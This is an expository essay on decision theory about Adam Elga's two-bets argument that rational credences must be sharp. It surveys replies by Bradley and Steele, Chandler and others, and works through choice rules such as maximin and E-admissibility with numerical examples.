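# Bradley and Steele's defence of imprecise credences against Elga's two-bets argument

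## Why does Elga say that imprecise credences lead to irrational choices?

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). On the standard Bayesian view, a rational agent has sharp credences, which means that each of her credences is a single number. Together these numbers form a single probability function, so her credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1. Many philosophers think that evidence is often too thin to support such exact credences. They allow a rational agent to have imprecise credences, each described by a set of numbers.

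In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga argued against imprecise credences. An agent who has them may turn down, one after the other, two bets that together guarantee her a profit. Elga thinks that no reasonable account of how she should choose can forbid this while leaving her credences imprecise in any meaningful sense. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied in *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?* (2014) that his standard of rationality is too demanding, and that agents with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The dispute also bears on other arguments that infer what an agent must believe from the requirement that her choices be coherent.

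### From one number to a set

A choice rule tells an agent with given beliefs and values which of the available options she may choose. A sharp agent can simply take the option with the highest expected utility, which she calculates by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by her credence in it and adding the products. Suppose a bet pays $50 if it rains and costs $4 if it doesn't, and her credence in rain is 0.2. The bet is worth 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 4 = $6.80 to her, and declining is worth $0, so she takes the bet.

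Evidence sometimes supports a precise credence. Someone who has tossed a biased coin thousands of times and seen 83% heads should have a credence close to 0.83 in heads on the next toss. Even very scanty evidence can be enough. Almost nobody knows anything about whether the number of humans born in 1984 was even, yet a credence near 0.5 is plainly right. Elga contrasts these cases with one in which a stranger approaches you on the street and pulls from a bag a regular tube of toothpaste, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-size tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? There are no statistics on what such people carry, and the possibilities have no obvious symmetry, so it would be odd to insist on 0.18, 0.54 or 0.91. A range such as [0.1, 0.8] looks like a more honest answer.

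Those who defend the range think that an agent with the same evidence and unlimited computing power would still go wrong by settling on one number. In a passage that Elga quotes, James Joyce calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

Another motive for imprecise credences is that they can accommodate choices many people make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a version of Daniel Ellsberg's example. An urn holds ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the rest blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". An agent with precise credences who maximises expected utility can't have both strict preferences, because the first requires red to be likelier than blue and the second requires the reverse. An agent whose credence in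 blue runs from 0 to 2/3 can make both choices if she is wary of bets whose odds she doesn't know.

Formally, a set of probability functions, called a representor, represents an imprecise agent's beliefs. It is like a committee whose members each have a precise credence in every proposition. The set carries more information than the ranges of credence for individual propositions. Bradley (2019) points out in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* that an agent with no evidence about a proposition has the range [0, 1] for both it and its negation, but the ranges alone don't show that any committee member who gives the proposition 0.7 gives its negation 0.3. Elga agrees that sets are better and talks of intervals only because the difference doesn't affect his argument.

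Each probability function in the set that represents the agent's credences gives an expected utility for each option. If all the functions rank the options the same way, the agent's choice is easy. If their rankings differ, maximising expected utility doesn't determine her choice, so she needs another rule, and Elga thinks there is no good one.

Elga holds that a rational person's credence must be sharp, but not that the evidence about the bag picks out one correct number. Two rational people could see the jellyfish and form different sharp credences.

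### The two bets

Let H be some proposition, say that it will rain tomorrow. A bookmaker offers an agent bet A and, as soon as she answers, offers her bet B. A loses her $10 if H is true and wins her $15 otherwise. B wins her $15 if H is true and loses her $10 otherwise.

Elga sets conditions that rule out the innocent explanations for a refusal. The agent knows the whole arrangement in advance, so B does not surprise her. Her opinion about H stays the same throughout, and she does not gain, lose or reconsider any evidence. Her utility is linear in money, so each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last and she is not averse to risk as such. Her betting does not affect whether H is true.

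The four possible outcomes of her two decisions compare as follows, where x is a sharp credence in H.

| She accepts | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value at credence x | Range for credence [0.1, 0.8] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | −$10 | +$15 | 15 − 25x | −5 to 12.5 |
| B only | +$15 | −$10 | 25x − 10 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | 0 | 0 |

A sharp agent always has reason to accept at least one of the bets. A has a positive expected value for her if x is below 0.6, and B has one if x is above 0.4. Every value of x satisfies at least one of these conditions, and values between 0.4 and 0.6 satisfy both. The two expected values also always add up to 5, so they cannot both be zero or less.

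For the agent with credence [0.1, 0.8], by contrast, the expected value of A ranges from a gain of $12.50 at the low end of her credences to a loss of $5 at the high end. For B, the gain is at the high end and the loss at the low end. It is natural to conclude that she may take or leave each bet, and therefore that she may reject both. But if she does, she gets nothing, when taking both would have guaranteed her $5.

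Elga notes that one can build a suitable pair of bets against any imprecise credence, however narrow the interval. Suppose an agent's credence in H is [0.50, 0.51]. Bet A loses her $12.30 if H is true and wins her $12.70 otherwise, while bet B wins her $12.45 if H is true and loses her $12.55 otherwise. A breaks even at a credence of 0.508 and B at 0.502, so for each bet, some credences in her interval favour taking it and others favour declining it. Taking both bets guarantees her a gain of 15 cents.

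Elga's main premise is that any perfectly rational agent in this situation accepts at least one of the bets. She need not accept both, since someone nearly certain of rain would expect to do better by taking only B. He rules out refusing both because that sequence of choices is dominated, meaning that it leaves her worse off, whether or not it rains, than another sequence she knew she could have chosen.

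Elga says he has no further argument for the premise that refusing both bets is irrational. He asks readers to imagine vividly an agent who refuses both and to agree that something has gone wrong with her, and many do. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, finds the premise so obvious that it needs neither argument nor a technical sense of "irrational", because refusing both bets would simply be "a stupid thing to do". Still, the rest of the case against imprecise credences depends on this intuition.

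### A forgone gain

Philosophers often discuss the two-bets problem alongside money pumps, and some call it a money pump, though the term fits loosely. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, reserves the term for cases in which an agent pays for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what she was facing. His opening example is a professor with cyclic preferences among three job contracts. The professor pays a dean $20 for each of three swaps and ends up with the original contract, $60 poorer.

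An agent who refuses both bets in the two-bets problem loses no money. The bookmaker is hardly an exploiter, since he loses $5 if she accepts both. Elga compares the case to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, except that here the bets together guarantee a gain. This difference affects how much the case can prove. Gustafsson thinks that giving an exploiter money for nothing is worrying in a way that merely ending up with the worse of two available sequences is not. If ending up with the worse sequence were always a mark of irrationality, he argues, sensible preferences would come out irrational in some cases with an endless series of offers. So the main premise cannot rest simply on the thought that one shouldn't pay for what one can have for free.

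In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) present a money pump against a related kind of agent, who, like Ellsberg's choosers, treats bets with known odds differently from bets with unknown odds. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, such an agent will prefer some gamble X to another gamble Y while knowing that once she learns whether a certain proposition is true, she will like Y at least as well as X, whatever the answer. Suppose she holds a slightly worse version of X, which she would definitely swap for Y after learning the answer. If she can pay a small fee to avoid learning it, she will, to stop her later self from swapping. She loses the fee, though she could have kept the same gamble without paying by turning down every offer. But the proof assumes that, given any two gambles, she prefers one or considers them equally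 good, and an agent with imprecise credences often does neither.

### The argument and the rules it rejects

Spelled out, Elga's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. If a perfectly rational agent can have imprecise credences, then there is an acceptable choice rule for her.
2. An acceptable rule forbids her to refuse both A and B in the two-bets problem.
3. An acceptable rule also leaves a range of choices open to her. In particular, if somebody offers her B on its own, she may take it or leave it.
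4. The only rules that satisfy both demands make her later choices answer to her earlier ones, by changing her opinions, by binding her to a plan, or by judging her sequence of actions as a whole.
5. No rule that works in any of these ways is acceptable.
6. So perfect rationality requires sharp credences.

The fourth step rests on Elga's search for rules that forbid refusing both bets. He writes that he can think of only three sorts, so a new sort would reopen the question. Others have looked for one, and Bradley examines rules by Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud, all of which forbid the double refusal.

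The second premise excludes permissive rules. The best-known is Isaac Levi's E-admissibility, on which an option is permissible only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one function in the representor. Refusing A passes this test because some functions put H at 0.6 or more, and refusing B passes because others put H at 0.4 or less, but no single function supports both refusals. Elga finds the same flaw in rules from Peter Walley, I. J. Good and Teddy Seidenfeld, among others. He also listed maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected utility across the representor is highest, but withdrew that charge in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012). Levi saw the consequence and accepted it. Seidenfeld once reported hearing that General George C. Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at odds of 1:2,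 and added that cowards may be rational.

Before Elga's 2010 paper, the economist Peter Hammond, in *Orderly Decision Theory* (1988), had put a similar example to Seidenfeld as an objection to Levi's rule, E-admissibility. Bradley therefore speaks of the "Hammond/Elga decision problem". In Elga's two-bets version, the agent has a safe opening move. If she accepts A, then whatever she does about B, some function in her representor counts the resulting pair of choices as the best available. Neither opening move is safe in Hammond's version, so one possible reply, a rule requiring her to avoid bad sequences from the start, does not help her there. Elga extended the objection from Levi's rule to every rule for imprecise credences.

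Strict rules have the opposite fault of requiring too much precision. Under the midpoint rule, an agent with credence [0.1, 0.8] bets as though her credence were 0.45. A is then worth $3.75 to her and B $1.25, so she takes both and collects her $5. But the rule also requires her to value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. Elga argues that if the evidence about the stranger's bag can't justify a credence of exactly 0.45, it can't justify a price of exactly $45 either, so the agent gains nothing by having imprecise credences.

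The midpoint rule turned out to be worse than this. In the errata, Elga credits Sarah Moss with showing that an agent who follows it can bet in ways that no agent with sharp credences would. For example, if the agent knows nothing about the three horses in a race, her credence that each will win is [0, 1], with a midpoint of 0.5. She therefore prices three $1 tickets, one on each horse, at 50 cents apiece, or $1.50 in total, even though exactly one of them will pay.

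The remaining rules link one choice to another. On one of them, the narrowing proposal, an agent who refuses A drops the credence functions on which A had positive expected value, so her credence shrinks from [0.1, 0.8] to [0.6, 0.8]. B's expected value is now between $5 and $10 on every function she has left, so she accepts it. If B had been the only bet on offer, her credence would have stayed wide and she could have accepted or refused it. Elga objects with an example. Suppose that her credence in rain is wide enough to let her put on either a rain poncho or a suede jacket. The proposal implies that if she puts on the poncho she must become confident that it will rain, and if she puts on the jacket she must become confident that it won't. But her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather, and she knows it. Of all Elga's objections to particular rules, this one seems the hardest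 to answer.

### Sally

The planning proposal leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged. When a rational agent refuses A, she also plans to accept B, and she carries out that plan unless something unforeseen happens. This rules out refusing both bets, but she may still refuse B when it is offered on its own, since she has then made no plan. Tom Dougherty had described the idea to Elga without endorsing it.

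Elga answers with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and has a highly imprecise credence in rain. In one case, she has just refused A and is now offered B. In the other, B is the only bet she is offered. In both cases, accepting B wins her $15 if it rains and loses her $10 if it doesn't, while refusing it brings her nothing. Her beliefs about the rain are the same, and she knows precisely what each choice would lead to. Since the two decisions are alike in every respect she cares about, refusing B must be rationally permissible in both cases or in neither. The planning proposal forbids her to refuse B only when she has already refused A, so Elga concludes that the proposal is wrong.

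Sally could get the sure $5 only by taking both bets, so she lost that chance when she refused A. Accepting B now would only expose her to a gamble about which her committee is divided. The argument does not apply in the same way if she accepted A, because the money at stake is then different. Taking B would guarantee her $5, and refusing it would leave her with a risky bet.

The argument relies on a general principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. Under this principle, how rational an option is at a given point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, not on paths she has already passed up.

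The obvious objection is that Sally's cases do differ, because after refusing A she has a plan that refusing B would break. Elga replies by asking whether Sally minds breaking plans. If she does, because it makes her feel guilty or causes her some trouble, then she cares about something besides money, and the example has changed. If she doesn't, it is a mystery why the broken plan should count against refusing B. One could make "Don't break plans!" a basic law of rationality, but Elga finds this about as plausible as "Don't break mirrors!", since you have a reason not to break a mirror only if you have something against breaking it.

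Defenders of resolute choice, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, hold that a rational agent must sometimes carry out her plan even when it no longer serves her desires. They point out that people who keep their plans tend to be better at getting what they want. In a footnote, Elga concedes that he cannot do this literature justice and refers the reader to an objection by Michael Bratman, which derives from J. J. C. Smart's complaint that some utilitarians worship rules for their own sake.

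Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice. Most require an agent to act against her present preference or to change it. One requires only that she stick to her plan as long as she does not prefer to abandon it. This mild version suits Sally well. Her committee is split over B, so she has no preference for refusing it, and she loses nothing by her own lights if she keeps to her plan. Gustafsson replies that if she has no preference for keeping to the plan either, it is hard to see what would be irrational about dropping it. That seems right, though Sally may still keep to her plan. The reply counts only against the claim that she must, but the planning proposal depends on that claim, because it is supposed to make the double refusal irrational and not just avoidable.

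On the last candidate, the sequence proposal, a series of actions can be irrational even when each action in it is permissible. Elga adapted it from ideas of Caspar Hare and Brian Weatherson. It permits refusing A and permits refusing B, but not refusing A and then B. Elga thinks the Sally argument still applies, even though the proposal lets her refuse B in either case. If perfect rationality includes avoiding irrational sequences, then Sally forfeits it by refusing B after refusing A but keeps it by refusing B alone, and yet the two decisions are alike in everything she cares about. Gustafsson also questions such verdicts, asking where the irrationality of the whole series comes from if the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order and none of her choices was irrational.

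These objections could also undermine Elga's own premise that refusing both bets is irrational. Suppose that B on its own is optional for Sally, as any defender of imprecise credences will say. The Sally argument then implies that B is still optional after she has refused A. If refusing A was also permissible, she has refused both bets by permissible steps. Elga takes this as proof that her credences were at fault from the start. Someone more attached to imprecise credences could take the same steps as a reason to doubt the premise.

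## Which of Elga's assumptions do Bradley and Steele reject?

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga relies on conditions of rationality that are too strong, and that agents with imprecise credences can choose rationally without meeting them. One such condition, which they call Retrospective Rationality, is that an agent's sequence of choices must never be dominated by another sequence she could have chosen. They also reject the idea that her decision about bet A should make no difference to her decision about bet B.

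### One choice or two

Suppose the bookmaker offered the bets together, and the agent had to choose once among both bets, A only, B only and neither. According to every function in her representor, taking both is worth $5 and taking neither is worth nothing, so she cannot justify taking neither. If her credence in H is [0.1, 0.8], she may choose any of the other three options. A only has the highest expected value on functions that assign H a probability below 0.4, B only on those that assign it a probability above 0.6, and both bets on those in between.

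The sure $5 rules out taking neither bet. Bradley's doctoral thesis, *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, gives a similar example with no sure gain. An agent may buy one of two tickets or neither. One ticket wins her £10 if some proposition is true and loses her £5 otherwise, and the other does the reverse. If her credence in the proposition is [0.2, 0.8], the expected value of each ticket runs from −£2 to £7. She can't hold both tickets, so no option has, on every credence function in her set, a higher expected value than buying neither.

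Elga's bookmaker offers his bets one at a time. Bradley contrasts this with a single choice about both bets, using two decision trees adapted from the 2014 paper. The first tree has one fork with four branches, and the second has a fork for bet A that leads to two further forks for bet B. In the second tree, the agent never chooses between $5 and nothing. Her committee is split at each fork, so she may refuse both bets, agreeing with some members about A and with the opposing members about B.

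An agent can turn down both bets while maximising expected utility each time. *How to be imprecise and yet immune to sure loss* discusses a proposal by Richard Bradley (not Seamus Bradley), on which someone with imprecise credences adopts a sharp credence for each decision and drops it afterwards. If she adopts 0.7 for the first decision, A is worth −$2.50 to her, so she rejects it. If she then adopts 0.3 for the second, B is worth −$2.50 and she rejects that too.

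In a blog post on sequences of choices, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls a plan "rationally choosable" if an agent could rationally pick it from a menu of complete plans, and "rationally implementable" if she could rationally follow it at each step. Refusing both bets is implementable for the imprecise agent but not choosable. Elga takes this mismatch as a sign that something is wrong with her credences, while Bradley and Steele think it is acceptable.

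### Looking back and looking ahead

Anyone who refuses both bets violates Retrospective Rationality, since she could have taken both and been $5 better off. Bradley and Steele object that the principle is no use to an agent who is still deciding what to do. She has to make the best decision she can at the time, and a principle that compares whole sequences of choices can't help her once she has already made some of them. If she has refused A, Retrospective Rationality would require her to accept B because of a pair of bets she can no longer take. Elga can't easily object to this part of the reply, because he claims in his own Sally argument that having refused A gives Sally no reason to accept B.

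The reply is less convincing at the first choice, because Elga's agent knows before she answers that B is coming and can work out what refusing both bets will cost her. So a critic can replace Retrospective Rationality with the more modest principle that an agent shouldn't set out on a course she can foresee will be dominated. That principle does help someone deciding what to do, so the complaint about uselessness doesn't apply to it.

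However, the modest principle does not always condemn refusing A, because refusing A doesn't commit the agent to refusing B. According to the functions above 0.6, accepting only B is the best of the four outcomes, and it requires refusing A. She can foresee a dominated sequence only if she also predicts that she will go on to refuse B.

Suppose she can predict this. If she would accept B after accepting A, then accepting A gets her $5 and refusing A gets her nothing, so refusing A is hard to defend.

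If she would refuse B even after accepting A, she could never have got the $5. She is then choosing between A alone and nothing, and her committee is split on that choice. So the objection from foresight succeeds against an agent who expects to accept B if she has accepted A and to refuse B if she has refused A. Bradley and Steele's point that hindsight is useless does not defend this agent, though it does defend one who refuses A while it is still open whether she will accept B.

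Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, offers a broader defence. He argues that theories of practical rationality evaluate decisions rather than outward actions, and he uses this to rebut money-pump and similar arguments. An agent can decide now about A, but she can't yet make the decision about B that she will face in a minute. At most she can form an intention and hope to keep it. If rationality concerns only the decisions open to her at a given moment, then she never chooses a bad sequence, even if she foresaw it. This would excuse far more than refusing both bets. The professor who pays a dean $60 to end up with the original contract could no longer be called irrational because of the lost $60, and any fault would have to lie in the cyclic preferences themselves.

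If no norms govern whole sequences of choices, it is puzzling that some sequences look so foolish. Doody, in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality…*, starts from someone who pays a nickel to trade a banana for an apple and another nickel to trade back. He suggests that people want to tell flattering but plausible stories about themselves, and that a sequence strikes us as irrational when the person could have hidden something unflattering and didn't. This fits the two bets rather well, since someone who refuses A and accepts B can seem to have been confident of rain all along, while refusing both reveals that she had no settled view. If that is why refusing both looks bad, the intuition behind Elga's premise is poor evidence of irrationality. But the explanation is speculative, and the $5 she gives up seems to explain the intuition at least as well.

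### Permitting a loss and requiring one

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Bradley wrote, Bradley and Steele defend rules on which refusing both bets is merely permissible. Jake Chandler, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich advocate a kind of rule that forbids refusing both. One such rule is a version of maximin for agents who plan ahead, and Bradley cites the 2014 paper alongside others that discuss it. Bradley and Steele don't rest their case on this rule, and according to the entry, they point out that it has counterintuitive consequences in other decision problems.

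Bradley and Steele's defence depends on the difference between a rule that permits an agent to refuse both bets and one that requires her to. Suppose she applies maximin to each bet separately. With credence [0.1, 0.8], the lowest expected value of A is −$5 and that of B is −$7.50, while refusing is worth $0, so she must refuse A and then B. She can't both follow her rule and collect the $5, which is a serious defect in the rule. A permissive rule leaves her free to take A, B or both, and she can still notice that the two bets together pay $5.

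A follower of isolated maximin knows from the start that she will refuse both bets, but someone with a permissive rule can't predict her later choice from the rule, so she may have no forecast to act on.

How bad it is to permit something depends partly on what permission means. In his thesis, which leaves sequences of choices aside, Bradley distinguishes several readings. On a strong reading, the permitted options are all equally good, and the agent should be equally happy with any of them. On a weaker one, they just haven't been ruled out as irrational. Bradley thinks that when evidence is very poor, the weaker kind of permission may be all that a theory of rational choice can provide. The agent's choice among the permitted options is then "arational", meaning that reason neither supports nor condemns it. On this reading, a rule that permits refusing each bet doesn't recommend refusing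 both.

The distinction isn't enough to defend imprecise credences on its own, though. A rule that allowed an agent to pick "neither" from the menu of four packages would be a bad rule, even if it also allowed her to pick "both". Merely permitting her to reject both bets in the two-bets problem is acceptable only if a sequence of choices is subject to weaker standards than a single choice. Elga denies this, since he assumes as a premise that a perfectly rational agent accepts at least one bet. The distinction therefore helps Bradley and Steele only if their case against Retrospective Rationality succeeds.

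### Does it matter what she did about A?

In the Sally argument, Elga says that if B is optional for Sally when offered alone, it must also be optional after she has refused A. Bradley and Steele reply that he is wrong to treat her decision about B as independent of what she did about A. Both bets depend on the same proposition, so a bet she has already made can change how the next one would affect her. They add that knowing B will be offered can also affect her decision about A.

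An insurance policy that pays out if a certain house burns down protects the owner of the house, but for a stranger it is just a gamble. This example seems to depend on risk aversion, though, or on money being worth less to people the more of it they have, and Elga has stipulated that Sally's utility is linear in money. If an agent with linear utility has a sharp credence x in rain and holds no other bet, accepting B adds 25x − 10 dollars to her expected winnings. B adds the same amount if she already holds A, because it turns an expectation of 15 − 25x into a certain 5.

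This objection is right about sharp agents but doesn't settle the matter for imprecise ones. A rule that depends only on how each of an agent's credence functions ranks accepting and refusing B will give the same verdict whether or not she holds A, but maximin won't. If she holds nothing, B's expected value could be as low as −$7.50, so she refuses it. If she holds A, refusing B leaves her with a bet whose expected value could be as low as −$5, while accepting B guarantees her $5, so she accepts. Her utility is linear in both cases. When she holds A, B protects her from her own ignorance of the odds, and a sharp agent doesn't need that protection.

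Bradley and Steele have a fair point against deciding each bet in isolation, but it doesn't apply to Sally, who refused A and so holds no earlier bet for B to offset. A defender of permissive rules can concede this. Elga devised the Sally argument against proposals that forbid her to refuse B after refusing A, and a permissive rule lets her refuse B whether or not she accepted A.

### Goods that cannot be ranked

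According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele also argue that an argument just like Elga's would show that no goods are incommensurable, which seems too strong a conclusion. Two goods are incommensurable here if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good.

We can build the parallel from Elga's own figures. Suppose a town council cares about homes and trees but can't say how many trees a home is worth. It considers a plan that would add 15 homes and remove 10 trees, finds the gain and the loss hard to compare, and votes the plan down. A month later, it rejects a plan that would add 15 trees and remove 10 homes, for the same reason. Together the plans would have given the town five more homes and five more trees. The arithmetic is the same as in the two-bets problem, with the council's weight for trees replacing the agent's credence in H. If Elga's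 argument is sound, it seems that a perfectly rational council must have an exact exchange rate between trees and homes.

If the council were indifferent about the first plan, regarding its gains and losses as equal, sparing a single extra tree should be enough to win its approval, but a council that is truly undecided may remain so. According to Mark Kaplan, whom the encyclopedia quotes, only the indifferent person lacks a preference because she has judged the options equally good. The undecided person has made no such judgement. Kaplan also denies that complete preferences are an ideal, because an agent who had them would hold more precise opinions than her evidence supports.

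A defender of Elga could accept the parallel and conclude that the council is irrational too. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, note that standard decision theory already implies this, because it requires a rational agent to rank any two options or judge them equally good. They think the theory needs revising, since people fail to meet this requirement all the time in ordinary life. But people can often violate a requirement that rationality does impose, so the parallel can't refute Elga. It does make his conclusion harder to accept, because anyone who accepts it must also call the council irrational. The parallel holds even though it will either rain or not, whereas there may be no truth about how many trees a home is worth, because Elga's argument needs only a split over each offer and a sure gain from accepting both.

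Isaac Levi had long treated indeterminate probabilities and unresolved conflicts of value alike. In a 1999 passage quoted in the encyclopedia, he says that both lead to predicaments in which a rational agent recognises more than one ranking of her options as permissible. She can then refuse A on one permissible ranking and B on another. Levi could therefore accept the double refusal as a consequence of a view he held for other reasons. Bradley and Steele instead argue that the principles that would forbid it are too demanding.

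The encyclopedia entry also concludes from the parallel that, even if there were no good choice rule for imprecise agents, this would not show that imprecise credences misdescribe rational belief, because suspending judgement about which option is better can be expected to cause trouble over a series of choices. Bradley takes the lack of a rule more seriously in his 2019 paper. He says there that sharp credences are appealing partly because they fit well with maximising expected utility, and that anyone who wants to replace them should at least try to supply a decision theory too.

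## What does an imprecise agent choose if she plans ahead?

An agent who knows that B is coming can work out how she would respond to B if she accepted A and if she refused it, and use this to decide about A. Decision theorists call this backward induction, or sophisticated choice. Whether it keeps her from refusing both bets depends on her choice rule and on how well she can predict her own choices.

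*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) illustrates the method with Odysseus. He would most like to sail past the Sirens untied and stay on board, but he knows that their song would make him jump into the sea. Since he can't count on himself to carry out that plan, he has his crew tie him to the mast. In the two-bets problem, the agent's preferences won't change. To predict her answer to B, she only has to assume that she will have the same credences then and follow the same choice rule.

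### Maximin with and without foresight

Suppose her credence in H is [0.1, 0.8] and she follows maximin, so she picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. She starts with bet B and works out the lowest expected value of accepting it and of rejecting it.

| What she did about A | Accept B | Refuse B | What maximin requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted it | $5 | −$5 | Accept B |
| Refused it | −$7.50 | $0 | Refuse B |

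So if she accepts A, she will end up with both bets and a sure $5, and if she refuses it, she will end up with neither bet and $0. She therefore accepts A and then B.

A maximin chooser who judges each bet separately refuses both. She has the same beliefs and rule as the agent who collects $5, so these can't explain the double refusal on their own. She goes wrong by leaving B out of her calculation when she decides about A.

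Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that a maximin chooser who looks ahead never refuses both of these bets, whatever her lowest and highest credences in H. If her lowest credence is above 0.4, B has a positive expected value on all her credence functions, so she will accept B if she refuses A. If it is 0.4 or less, refusing A has a lowest expected value of at most $0. Accepting A is worth at least $5 on every function, because she can add B to it, or keep A alone if that is better. She therefore accepts A.

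Maximin also avoids the Sally argument, because it requires Sally to refuse B whether she has just refused A or was never offered it. It requires her to accept B only if she already holds A, and in that case, as Mahtani points out, the lowest expected values of her options are different.

### Elga's concession and Chandler's weaker principle

Teddy Seidenfeld had pressed closely related points on Elga by email. Sahlin, who with Peter Gärdenfors had proposed one of the rules that Elga rejected, defended maximin against Elga's objection in *Unsharp sharpness*, written with Weirich. Chandler made the same point, and so did Bradley and Steele in their 2014 paper. In his errata, Elga agrees that an agent who knows she follows maximin, and expects to follow it later whatever she does now, must accept both bets. He grants that the rule escapes the criticisms in his original paper, but adds that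 it has surprising consequences elsewhere, such as sometimes requiring an agent to pay to avoid information.

He may have conceded more than he had to. His argument also required an acceptable rule to leave B optional when it is the only bet on offer, but maximin requires an agent with credence [0.1, 0.8] to refuse it. Still, maximin doesn't effectively make her a sharp agent, as the midpoint rule might. She will pay at most $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, and she will want at least $80 to issue such a ticket herself. A sharp agent with linear utility has no such gap between her buying and selling prices.

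Chandler also reconstructs Elga's main premise as the claim that a rational agent will accept at least one of the bets, provided that she knows B will be offered and her credence in H doesn't change. Chandler then weakens this premise by also requiring that the agent know her own credences and be certain that her credence in H will stay the same, that she will choose rationally when B is offered, and that she will remember whether she accepted A.

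Maximin satisfies the weaker principle. E-admissibility, the non-dominated-set rule and interval dominance violate it. Interval dominance is the most lenient of the three and forbids an option only if its highest expected utility is below the lowest expected utility of some alternative. Chandler leaves open whether the principle is satisfied by maximax, which picks the option whose highest expected utility is greatest. For Elga's bets, it seems to be. After refusing A, a maximax chooser would refuse B only if her highest credence in H were 0.4 or lower, but then A would be worth at least $5 on all her credence functions and she wouldn't have refused it. With credence [0.1, 0.8] in H, she accepts A and refuses B, because A is worth $12.50 at a credence of 0.1.

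Chandler objects that Elga gives no reason to accept the stronger principle instead of the weaker one, and so has no case against imprecise credences as such. But the two principles differ only slightly. Elga already stipulates that the agent is sure her opinion about H won't change, and it isn't much to ask of a perfectly rational agent that she know her own mind and remember what she did a moment ago. Elga could therefore adopt the weaker principle without giving up much. The more serious problem for him is that a well-known rule for imprecise agents satisfies the weaker principle.

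Bradley and Steele defend rules that allow refusing both bets, so they have to reject the weaker principle as well as Elga's. Chandler doesn't argue that the weaker principle is true, but notes that a good argument for it would help to settle which rule imprecise agents should follow.

### When the answer to B stays open

The non-dominated-set rule forbids an option only if every function in the representor ranks the same alternative above it. An agent with credence [0.1, 0.8] in H may therefore accept or refuse B, whatever she did about A. If she accepted A, adding B lowers her expected payoff from $12.50 to $5 on the function that gives H 0.1, but raises it from −$5 to $5 on the function that gives H 0.8. If she refused A, accepting B has an expected payoff of −$7.50 on the first function and $10 on the second, while refusing it has an expected payoff of $0 on both. Since she can't tell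 from the rule which answer she will give to B, her decision about A is no longer a choice between both bets and neither, as it was under maximin.

In their 2016 paper, Bradley and Steele extend the rule to choices whose consequences depend on what the agent chooses later. Each function gives an option a set of expected utilities, one for each way the agent might permissibly go on. On a given function, option X is worse than option Y only if the highest number in X's set is below the lowest number in Y's. The rule forbids X only if a single alternative is better than X in this sense on every function.

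Bradley and Steele devised this version for decisions about whether to gather evidence, but it can also be applied to Elga's bets. On a function that gives H the probability x, accepting A has the set of expected values {5, 15 − 25x}, and refusing A has the set {25x − 10, 0}. In each set, the first value is for then accepting B and the second is for refusing it. At x = 0.1 the sets are {5, 12.5} and {−7.5, 0}, so accepting A is better. At x = 0.8 they are {5, −5} and {10, 0}, which overlap, so neither option is better. Accepting A is therefore better on some functions but not all, and refusing A is better on none, so she may do either. Since she may also accept or refuse B, she may refuse both bets but never has to.

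The set for refusing A at x = 0.8 includes 0 as well as 10 because, as Bradley and Steele stress, the agent can't assume she will accept B after refusing A. In terms of the committee, the member who gives H 0.8 would like to refuse A and then accept B, for an expected $10, but the whole committee will decide about B and may reject it.

Bradley and Steele chose the most permissive plausible way of handling sets of values, which has an odd result when the agent's credence is narrower. Suppose her credence in H is [0.35, 0.55]. Every function then gives A a positive expected value, between $1.25 and $6.25, so she would have to accept A if she considered it by itself. If she plans ahead, she may refuse it, because at x = 0.55 accepting A has the set {5, 1.25} and refusing it has the set {3.75, 0}, and these overlap. The expected value of B then runs from −$1.25 to $3.75, so she may refuse B as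 well. A short-sighted agent with the same beliefs and the simple rule would have accepted A.

This happens because the rule compares the best that could follow refusing A with the worst that could follow accepting it. If she is equally likely to accept B whether or not she accepts A, accepting A is worth $1.25 more to her on that function, and refusing it looks like a mistake. So the extended rule probably permits too much. The verdict for the wider credence [0.1, 0.8] doesn't depend on this comparison, because on the function that gives H a probability of 0.8, refusing A is $5 better than accepting it if her chance of accepting B is the same either way.

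Levi's E-admissibility gives the same verdicts on Elga's bets. It permits an option only if there is a single function on which that option is at least as good as every alternative, whereas the non-dominated-set rule allows the function to differ from one alternative to the next. The two rules can disagree only when there are at least three options. Suppose the agent must choose one of A, B and a sure $2. Neither A nor B is better than $2 on every function, so the non-dominated-set rule permits her to take the $2. But on every function at least one of the bets is worth $2.50 or more, so the $2 is never the best option and E-admissibility forbids it. If she could also toss a fair coin to choose between A and B, that option would be worth exactly $2.50 on every function, and both rules would forbid the $2.

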